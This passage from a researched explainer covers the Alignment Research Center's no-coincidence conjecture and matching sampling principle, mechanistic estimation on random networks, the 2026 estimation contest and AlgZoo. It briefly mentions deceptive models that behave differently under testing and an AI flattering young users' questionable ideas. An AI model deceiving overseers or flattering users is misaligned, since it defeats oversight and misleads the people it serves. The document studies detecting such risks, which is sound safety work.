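| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation rises towards 1. Tanh removes correlation more slowly than shifted ReLU does because tanh is closer to linear. About 93% of the weight in tanh's series is on the linear term, k, so each layer removes only about 7% of a small correlation.

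### The conjecture for random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 concerns tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, n outputs, n neurons in each layer and a depth proportional to log n. A network has property P if none of the 2ⁿ possible input strings makes all n outputs negative. As in ARC's version, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that every network with P has a polynomial-length explanation that V accepts, while 99% of random networks have no explanation that V accepts.

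The depth has to grow with n because some inputs start out very similar. Two strings that differ in one entry have a correlation of 1 − 2/n. In a tanh network, the gap between this correlation and 1 grows by about 18% per layer at first, so separating the strings takes a number of layers roughly proportional to log n.

As worded, though, the property is not rare. Each output number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each input produces an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is 1. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. V would have to accept all of these networks, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. ARC's version avoids this problem because it has 2²ⁿ relevant inputs.

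A small change, such as requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative, would repair the conjecture. For n = 40, we would then expect about a million hits, and the probability of none would be around 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ if the outputs were independent. A network with ten layers and 16 bits per weight has only about 10⁷⁷⁰⁶⁴ possible settings, so we would not expect even one of them to have no hits by luck.

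It is harder to establish whether the outputs are independent enough. The theorem relies on a perturbative approximation, which treats the network as infinitely wide and then adds corrections of order 1/n for a network of width n. For n = 40 that is a few per cent, whereas a single hit in the repaired version has a probability of one in a million. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that random reversible circuits do better, because the dependence between their outputs is exponentially small. Networks might have to be exponentially wide to match them.

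The approximation also describes a fixed set of inputs as the network gets wider, but the conjecture concerns 2ⁿ inputs to a network with only n neurons per layer. These inputs include pairs x and −x, which the theorem excludes. A tanh network without added constants ("biases") always gives opposite outputs on such a pair.

Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. They offer it as the "correct" neural-network counterpart of ARC's conjecture and hope that others will work on it.

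### Low loss as the surprising property

Developers don't train networks to avoid all-negative outputs. The Alignment Research Center says the surprising thing about a trained network such as GPT-4 is that its loss on its training data is far lower than a random network's. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so a language model with low loss assigns high probability to the words that come next.

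The commenter who wanted ARC to connect its conjecture to networks sketched a version based on this fact. The sketch replaces circuits with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has the property if its average loss is low on text generated by a computable random process. This text must be considerably more predictable than uniformly random characters. The rest follows ARC's conjecture. The commenter didn't specify what counts as low loss or how to choose a random transformer.

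The transformer version also seems open to the sampling problem that led ARC to abandon its first version for circuits. V may be able to ignore the explanation and test T on a modest sample of text, because V only has to reject 99% of random transformers, and a random transformer is very unlikely to predict even a modest sample well. The commenter argued that this would not work because a few inputs cannot disprove a claim about an average, but V does not need to disprove the claim to meet the 99% requirement.

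V must also accept every transformer with low average loss, including any that do badly on its test texts. Using more test texts can solve this problem. Suppose a transformer has a million weights of 16 bits each, and its loss on any text is between 0 and 1. By a standard bound on sampling errors, 600 million random texts would almost certainly measure the average loss of *every* such transformer to within 0.1. If V can generate pseudorandom texts that work as well, it doesn't need an explanation of the transformer. The conjecture would then be true, but we would learn nothing from it about a network's structure.

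The versions for circuits and random networks avoid this because a hit is too rare to find by sampling. Average loss on ordinary text is one of the easiest things to sample. This leaves a trade-off between realism and difficulty, which shows up when we compare the three versions:

| Version | Object | Surprising property | Distance from a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Reversible circuit | No input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros | Large: there are no weights or training data |
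| Dunbar and Aaronson | Wide tanh network | No input of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output | Smaller: it is a network, but the property has no connection to a useful task |
| Commenter's sketch | Transformer | Low average loss on predictable text | Smallest: trained language models have this property |

### Random weights and trained weights

All three versions use random objects as a baseline, but none treats a trained model as a typical random object. The baseline describes what to expect from a network without any special structure. It also roughly describes a model before training, which usually starts from random weights. A trained model predicts text far better than the baseline, and under a no-coincidence principle for networks, there would be a reason for this.

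Dunbar and Aaronson's calculation does not extend to the trained model. It assumes that the weights in each layer are independent of everything in earlier layers. Training adjusts all the layers together to fit the same data, so the weights come to depend on one another and the formula for C(k) may no longer hold.

Another difficulty is that V is allowed some mistakes, so it can accept any network whose weights are clearly not random draws. Training probably leaves many statistical traces in the weights, and a verifier that checked only for these traces could accept every trained model without explaining its behaviour. The hard cases for V are networks that have the rare property even though their weights look random, and these may be very different from the networks that companies deploy.

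Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar gap. ARC states the average-case form of its matching sampling principle for random instances of an architecture, but it hopes to explain trained models.

There is some evidence about trained networks, but only very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers do so, and used this to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random starting points, and compared each proof's length with the tightness of its bound. These proofs are stronger than anything ARC's conjectures require, but they depended on people understanding the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be possible for large models. Hilton describes a draft on the same task as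 an early attempt to turn researchers' "stories" about a network into semi-formal explanations.

### Would a lookup table count as an explanation?

Another commenter on ARC's post asked whether low loss might have a disappointing explanation, namely that the network has learned a compressed lookup table of its training data and fills the gaps between entries. The explanation would then have to contain the whole table, with all its special cases. The commenter accepted that very low loss probably also requires something like intelligence, but argued that low loss comes mostly from a vast amount of knowledge, since many words are predictable without much reasoning.

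Neyman replied that an explanation would contain such facts. ARC's best guess was that an explanation would model the statistical distribution of the network's internal values. If the network has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", the statistical model would learn this too, and the fact would be part of the explanation for the low loss. He added that ARC had not fully worked out this idea and that he could not answer some obvious follow-up questions.

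A lookup table can count, at least in part, as an explanation because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows an explanation to be as large as the network. But a table that only restates the network's answers explains very little, so ARC needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

One candidate is "surprise accounting", which adds up how surprising the facts in an explanation are and how surprising the behaviour remains once we know them. The best explanation has the lowest total. Adding a table entry that takes 10 bits to state and makes one prediction 10 bits less surprising leaves the total unchanged, while adding a grammatical rule that takes 100 bits to state but saves one bit on each of 10,000 predictions lowers it by 9,900 bits. Hilton suggests that searching for the best explanation of a model's loss should encourage rich explanations of its behaviour in general. A developer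 could then adjust the explanation to focus on rare, harmful behaviour. He concedes that the accounting is still partly informal, because the totals depend on what we assume a typical circuit or network is like.

Neyman's answer did not satisfy the commenter, who replied that a model known to be a large collection of learned rules could still be dangerous, because the rules could interact badly. The commenter also thought that modelling a network's internal values was an easier part of alignment than recognising a catastrophic output and convincing others that it was one, especially if the harm came from many outputs that each looked minor. Some harms also depend on how people use a model after its release, which the training data might not reveal. The commenter's example was young people who treat an AI as a mentor and have their questionable ideas praised when they should be challenged.

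The part of the objection about knowledge is also a problem for explanations that are nearly complete. If a model's ability to plan accounts for a thousandth of its improvement over a random network, an explanation could cover 99.9% of the improvement and leave out planning. The Alignment Research Center says it can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal values, because it wants to explain the low loss in full.

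## What does the matching sampling principle claim?

ARC spent years trying to define a good explanation by listing properties it should have, such as how many bits of surprise it removes. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) recalls that this work made some progress, but it was hard to see why any particular property was necessary. In 2025 ARC began to define an explanation by its use, requiring that it let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would.

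The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that it previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough, but can now use proofs or experiments to compare its methods with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an ARC paper, attributes ARC's later results on random networks to adopting the goal of matching sampling. This goal also fits the safety problem. If a network includes a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the detector's average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

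The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an estimate is always possible.

### The full statement

Let M be a network's architecture (its fixed layout) and θ its parameters. The network M_θ takes a context c and an input x, both strings of random bits, and returns a number. Random bits can represent realistic inputs because the first part of the network can be a generator that turns them into text or images. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c.

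The main version is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than order |θ|, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. **Time.** G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ.
2. **Accuracy.** On average over random c, the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

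3. **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The expected squared error of an average over N independent runs is the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² runs give exactly the bound above. If ε = 0.01 and the output is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25. Sampling then takes 10,000 runs and has a typical error of 0.005.

The same G has to work for every θ, while π can depend on θ but not on c or ε. ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to update π alongside θ during training, and partly because it thinks an object with much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence.

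A variant removes ε by setting it to 1, so that G has to match the accuracy of a single run in about the time one run takes. Replacing the network with one that reads m inputs and averages m runs recovers the other tolerances, because averaging divides the variance by m, which corresponds to ε² = 1/m. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the main version needs one G that works for every m.

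### Reasoning from structure

ARC doesn't define "mechanistic" but illustrates it with an example. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a simple heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0. We run it on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information has to estimate 100/2ⁿ (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100), because the output is known for only a hundred inputs and there is no known reason why the others should be similar.

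If the network always returns 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is off by almost 1. ARC accepts this because it believes a short explanation of the network's behaviour exists, and π is supposed to supply it. The principle would be false if some network's samples showed a clear pattern that no short π accounted for.

A later account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule applies to parts of the network too, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator can't treat them as correlated in general. The rule is meant to help with deceptive models, whose behaviour in tests is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. ARC makes an exception for data from the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because nothing has optimised those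 facts to mislead the developer.

The rule does allow random choices. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want to estimate the average of λ up to 2³⁰, and its values at 1,000 random numbers in that range add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values are unrelated. It then counts each unchecked value as zero, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

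If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size, and the mechanistic estimate is much closer to it. But nobody has proved that they do, and the estimate could be very poor if they don't. ARC claims that some argument would then reveal the pattern, and that π could include that argument.

### Why structure might be enough

Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and mean propagation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would be enough to notice the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a structural cause.

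One possible cause is that several gates share inputs. In that case π can describe the resulting correlations, and G can use them to correct its estimate without running the circuit. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason for the 49%, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

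If G has time for only 512 of the combinations, it can count half of the rest as ones. When the outputs are like coin flips, the expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This fourfold improvement is useful but not dramatic, and examples like this are why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for every θ would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

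The catastrophe detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions shows how large the advantage could be. Estimating the 10⁻¹⁸ probability that all three hold could take about three million runs, a million for each condition, instead of 10¹⁸. Three million is a bare minimum, because a given condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs, which would make the estimated product zero. About 300 million runs would usually bring the product within 20% of the true value, while direct sampling would need more than 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

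However, this estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If the third condition always held when the first two did, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. The example is also only partly mechanistic, because it still uses sampling to estimate how often each condition holds. A fully mechanistic estimator would need an explanation of why each condition is rare, which ARC notes might reduce the work further.

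The accuracy condition alone does not guarantee such an advantage. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction to the principle written outside ARC, points out that for a very rare event, even guessing zero without any analysis gives a tiny squared error.

### Random questions

ARC's first attempt at the principle had no context c, so the network had a single average output. π could just contain that average, and G could copy it. This would satisfy the conditions on time, accuracy and length without describing any of the network's structure.

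Each context c gives a different question about M_θ. Since π is fixed before c is drawn, it could store the answers only by listing one for every possible c. If c has 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ answers, far too many for an explanation the size of a network. The idea is that an explanation of the network's structure should let the estimator answer typical questions about M_θ, not just one.

A single number in π could still be a good guess if the answers are similar for different c. Suppose each individual output is 0 or 1, and the average output varies with c around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Always answering 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01, which is lower than the error from averaging 20 samples but much higher than the error from averaging 1,000. G has to satisfy the bound for every ε, so this guess is not enough.

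ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because some questions are too hard. For example, c could be a program that M_θ runs on x. If G had to be accurate for every c, it would need to estimate the average output of even the hardest programs without advice specific to them, since π cannot depend on c.

### Does the estimator have to check the explanation?

The matching sampling principle allows G to assume that π is true, and it sets no limit on G's error if π is false. In the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, a verifier has to reject 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it receives.

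The Alignment Research Center defends this with the example of a training process that tries many random settings of θ and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than one would expect from its structure. Someone who watched the search would know that θ was unlucky but might have no short proof of it. They could only assert it in π, and G would have to accept the assertion without proof.

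ARC also considered a version in which G can check π, but G would need about |θ| times as long to run, where |θ| is the number of bits in θ. An example is a network that behaves like a separate random function for each θ. A search through all 2^|θ| settings can find one whose average output deviates from 0.5 by about √|θ| times the usual amount. An estimator without information about the search then has a squared error about |θ| times larger than usual, and needs about |θ| times more computation to compensate. For a network with a million bits of parameters, estimates could take a million times longer, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

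### Building the explanation during training

The main version implies only that π exists, while the train-and-explain version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters θ = T(s), there has to be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(s). E's running time can be at most on the order of T's. G then has to meet the same conditions, with the error averaged over both c and s.

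The seed contains all the random choices made in training, including the initial weights and the order of the data. E can therefore follow all of training and build up π as T builds up θ. ARC hopes that E would need about as much compute as T, which would double the compute needed for training. The formal statement is looser and would allow E to use any fixed multiple of T's compute, such as 1,000 times as much.

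The versions differ mainly in their quantifiers. The main version has "for every θ there is a π", so it covers the worst possible parameters but allows unlimited time to find the explanation. The train-and-explain version has "for every T there is an E", where T and E work under similar limits. If both had unlimited time, T could choose the worst θ and E the best π, which recovers the main version. With limited time, the average over seeds also allows E to fail on a small share of training runs.

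That average is necessary because a training algorithm without random choices always produces the same θ, so E could have the right π written into it and print it. Random seeds prevent this, much as random contexts prevent π from listing the answers. But the statement still allows a different E for each T and gives no method for constructing one.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) propose a broader version, which they call bold, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They conjecture that a mechanistic procedure with access to the training history, or other process that selected the parameters, can match *any* estimation procedure. This would include importance sampling, which samples rare cases more often and then corrects for having done so. It would also mean that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by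 reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### One estimator for every program

A universal Turing machine is a simple computer that can run any program. In an important special case of the principle, M is such a machine and θ is the program it runs on (c, x). ARC stops every program after a million steps so that running time is not an issue. The claim is then that a *single* estimator G can estimate the average output of every program, given a suitable explanation that is at most about as long as the program.

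This case would imply the main version for all other architectures. Any network M_θ can be written as a program that contains the instructions for M followed by the parameters θ. The instructions add the same length for every θ. An estimator for M can write out this program and pass it to G, along with the explanation that works for the program. The time limit has to be high enough for the network to finish.

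The principle also has a version for random programs, in which c is the program and there is no θ. This version needs no explanation, because π describes θ. As 1/ε² grows, G still has to converge to the right answer for every program, since each one has some chance of being drawn, but it can converge slowly. Only about one in a billion random strings starts with a particular 30-bit program, so a large error on it barely affects the average. If outputs are 0 or 1, the bound guarantees a squared error below 0.01 on that program only when 1/ε² exceeds about 27 billion. ARC expects that G would have to use the extra time to search for structure without help from an explanation.

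ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats random instances like these as the starting point for the programme. ARC compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random-weight networks as the base case. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each small change during training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

### What is left without the word "mechanistic"?

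Random sampling satisfies the time and accuracy conditions for every network and needs no explanation to do so, so without the third condition the principle would be a textbook fact about averages. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes, "mechanistic" therefore has to exclude sampling.

The principle also has to exclude an enormous lookup table. The main version allows a different G for each architecture, so if an architecture has a fixed size, G could store the answer for every combination of θ and c. The table would be too large to build, but looking up an entry would be fast. The universal version rules out such a table because one finite program has to handle programs of every length, but it does not exclude sampling.

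None of the obvious precise substitutes for the word seems to work:

- **No random choices.** A sampler could use a fixed list of inputs that happens to be representative, and ARC allows mechanistic estimators to make random choices anyway.
- **No running the network.** This would stop G from checking the 1,024 combinations in the circuit that depends on only ten bits.
- **A large improvement over sampling.** Anyone could check this without asking how G works, but it is false in general, since G improves on sampling by only a factor of four when it checks 512 of those combinations. ARC could make the claim only for networks with a lot of structure, but it would then have to define structure.

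Hilton says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can now confidently classify most algorithms by asking whether they ever assume that an unknown reason behind one result also applies elsewhere. He concedes that outsiders could not use this as a definition to check ARC's judgement, and calls finding such a definition a big part of the project. ARC has also described mechanistic methods as breaking a network into simple pieces that cannot "conspire" against the person analysing it. One staff member suggests that, in practice, this means the errors in the separate terms of an estimate should be unrelated, and suspects that this is a much weaker requirement than the rule about unseen behaviour.

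The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" matters less for particular problems. Without agreeing on what the word means, people can check that an algorithm never runs the network and that it needs less computation than sampling. But refuting the general principle would require showing that every mechanistic estimator fails on some architecture, and nobody can yet state precisely which estimators count as mechanistic.

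## How do mechanistic estimates compare with sampling so far?

ARC has compared mechanistic estimates with sampling on a series of specific problems. Mechanistic estimates clearly outperform sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights. On trained networks, they have matched sampling only for models with a few dozen parameters or fewer.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

In ARC's first experiments, in 2024, the best methods did not analyse the network's structure. Hilton and Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, used small language models with up to four layers. They gave each model random text in which every token (a word or part of a word) was chosen independently. They then tried to estimate how often the model would rank an arbitrary token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token.

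They chose tokens for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates with about a billion runs. Each estimation method had only enough compute for about 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually produce no examples.

ARC's best "white-box" method ran the model on a sample of inputs and split the values in its last hidden layer into two parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. This did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which oversamples the rare cases. The white-box method would not count as mechanistic in ARC's later sense, because it relies on sampled runs. ARC then turned to simpler problems on which it could prove results.

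### Multiplying random functions

One of these problems is to estimate what fraction of all directions lies inside every one of k random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. This fraction is also the probability that a random input activates all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network.

We can describe each half-space by a function that is 1 inside it and 0 outside, so the answer is the average of the product of these k functions. ARC's algorithm multiplies the functions one at a time. The exact product soon becomes too complicated to store, so after each multiplication the algorithm replaces it with a low-degree polynomial.

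For example, take two half-spaces whose perpendicular directions are 60° apart. The true answer is 1/3. If we keep only the constant term, each function becomes 1/2 and the estimate is 1/4. If we also keep the linear term, each function becomes about 0.5 + 0.399z, where z is the input's position along that half-space's perpendicular direction and is standard normal. The two z values have correlation 0.5, so the estimate is 0.25 + 0.399² × 0.5, or about 0.330.

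ARC's general rule is to keep the features of the current product that usually affect the final average most. The designer can work out which features these are from the known distribution of the functions still to come. They are the leading eigenfunctions of a matrix-like object that describes the remaining functions, and the largest eigenvalue left out bounds the average squared error.

Hilton says ARC proved that the half-space method's error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's as the amount of computation grows, and that it shrank slightly faster in tests. The tests counted one polynomial term as one sample, although a term takes more computation, so they do not show how much computation the method needs before it overtakes sampling.

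ARC applied the same approach to two other problems:

- **Random constraint satisfaction.** Count the assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, in which each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause is a function that is 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise.
- **Random permanents.** Estimate the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s.

ARC reports that its mechanistic estimates roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and formulas, ignoring logarithmic factors, but that it is further behind on permanents. Matching sampling is trivial if the matrix entries are 1 and −1, because the products that make up the permanent are then uncorrelated. ARC says the method has generally worked when the problem is symmetrical enough. It has released these results as internal notes, and none of the problems involves trained parameters.

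### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's most complete result is about multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Wu and colleagues study networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each, whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average outputs over normally distributed inputs without running it.

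The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, so it passes means, covariances and higher-order cumulants from layer to layer, up to a chosen order K. In a network with two hidden layers, the simplest version (K = 1) works roughly like this:

1. Each neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs. The total has mean 0 and a variance of about 2.
2. ReLU replaces negative totals with 0. The result has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.
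3. Each neuron in the second layer adds up these results using its own weights. If its weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to 2, its total has a mean of 0.56 and an estimated variance of 1.36.
4. The algorithm treats this total as normally distributed, which gives a mean of about 0.80 after ReLU.
5. The output weights combine the second-layer means into the final estimate.

The first two steps are exact if the algorithm uses each neuron's own variance, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is also normal. So the estimate is exact for a network with one hidden layer, whether its weights are trained or random. Errors start in the second hidden layer, where the weighted sums are only approximately normal and the simplest version of the algorithm ignores the covariances between neurons. Higher values of K correct for more of these errors.

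Applying cumulant propagation directly was not accurate enough. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically only about 1/√n, so approximating it roughly does little harm. But a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) does not shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When K is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as width increased.

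A third change, for K of 3 or more, is to store the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form. This reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of order ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each. The basic algorithm takes time of the same order. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the compressed algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster. In both theorems, ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

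When K = 2, updating the covariances takes about n³ steps per layer, as much computation as n runs of the network. The resulting error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to match. For n = 256, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm would match the accuracy of about 65,000 runs with the computation of 256. But these constants grow with depth, and the theorems don't establish how wide a network must be for the algorithm to outperform sampling.

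Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion runs per network to find the true averages. At a width of 256, their best mechanistic estimates beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the K = 4 version did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, increasing K could increase the error.

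They conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Their measurements roughly fit this. The bound grows with the depth L, a problem that sampling does not have. The comparisons count arithmetic operations instead of running time, and ARC says its unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

**Rare events.** Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. Using the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It beat every alternative they tried down to about one in 50 million. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. Estimating the probability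 of rare events is the application ARC cares about most, but the events in this test are rare by chance in a random network, not because training produced a hidden mechanism.

Mechanistic estimates can also help train networks. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using gradient descent to lower an estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the smaller network's weights stop being random.

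### The 2026 estimation contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and can use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

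In the first main round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). That round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the entrants' own reports with help from a language model. One team cut the error of the third-order cumulant method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. The same team's better entry ran the network on such a set and corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer, which reduced the error by about 18%.

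For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. The participant 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that mechanistic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on these networks, though this figure is unofficial. 504aldo's entry, a third-order cumulant method, was tenth out of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. A language model wrote the code, and 504aldo fitted some of its constants to eight of the contest's public networks.

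The conjectured error formula explains much of this reversal. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which lowers (L/n)³ by a factor of 512. Sampling gained no comparable advantage, because the budget in each phase was enough for about 65,000 plain runs of the network. Phase 2 therefore supports ARC's claims about wide, shallow networks, but does not show that mechanistic methods can work well on deep ones.

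Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and one participant says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The public rankings could still change, because AIcrowd will decide the prizes by running the final entries on networks that nobody has seen.

### The base case and the inductive step

In ARC's comparison with a proof by induction, the results on wide random networks cover only part of the base case. Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error is very small.

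The inductive step, updating the explanation as training changes the weights, is harder because training can make particular high-order relationships among neurons important. A layer of 256 neurons has about 175 million groups of four. In a wide random network, the relationships within these groups are weak enough that an algorithm can ignore most of them. But training might create a strong relationship in one group, for instance because a later neuron responds only when all four are active, and an algorithm that stops at third-order cumulants would miss it.

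ARC suspects that an explanation could list the relationships worth tracking, and that a second algorithm could update the list after each training step. Another idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random, and have the estimator treat the trained network as a typical member of it. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to invert. The important structure would then be in the scrambled result, not in the weights.

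### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks. The goal is to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights. ARC has spent the longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons.

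| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate yet |

The 10-parameter model has to find the second-largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which is the smaller one. Its choice depends on the sign of a quantity Δ, which should change exactly where x₀ = x₁. ARC showed that the possible inputs fall into six regions, and that in each one Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the larger coefficient always pushes Δ toward the correct sign, so the model makes no mistakes. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured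 rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

ARC uses surprise accounting, the measure introduced earlier, to decide whether an explanation like this amounts to full understanding. A fact as unlikely as one coin flip counts as one bit. For this model, the total surprise is about 40 bits:

- Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, adds 14 bits.
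- Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits.
- Finding that the coefficients almost match in the other two regions adds 22 bits, or 11 for each.
- Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact.

ARC then compares this total with how strongly training selected the model. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random settings would be 10 bits of selection. ARC claims full understanding when the total surprise is no greater than the selection. ARC considers 40 bits plausible here because training probably had to push the coefficients very close together.

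For the 32-parameter model, checking every region separately would already make the explanation too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller model.

The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, too many to check one by one. The surprise of a case-by-case explanation would also far exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is an upper limit on the selection that training could have applied.

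ARC therefore looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. For example, after the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, they would hold about 1.2 and 0.3. Three more neurons track similar quantities, such as the maximum with one earlier number left out.

Using this idea, ARC built a 99% accurate model by hand, but it has 22 hidden neurons and does not explain how the trained model works. Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC has not worked out how the small errors in its descriptions add up. ARC recognises parts of the mechanism but cannot turn them into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy.

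The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that matching sampling on this model would be "a major research breakthrough". Although the model is tiny, sampling is hard to match because ten thousand runs need only about 60 million arithmetic operations and would typically measure the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC expects that matching it will require an algorithm that combines the search for meaningful neurons with the symmetry-based checks it used on the smaller models. It has published the problem as an open challenge. Since one estimate could be close by luck, entrants can test their methods on many copies of the model with random noise added to the weights.

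### The distance to a frontier model

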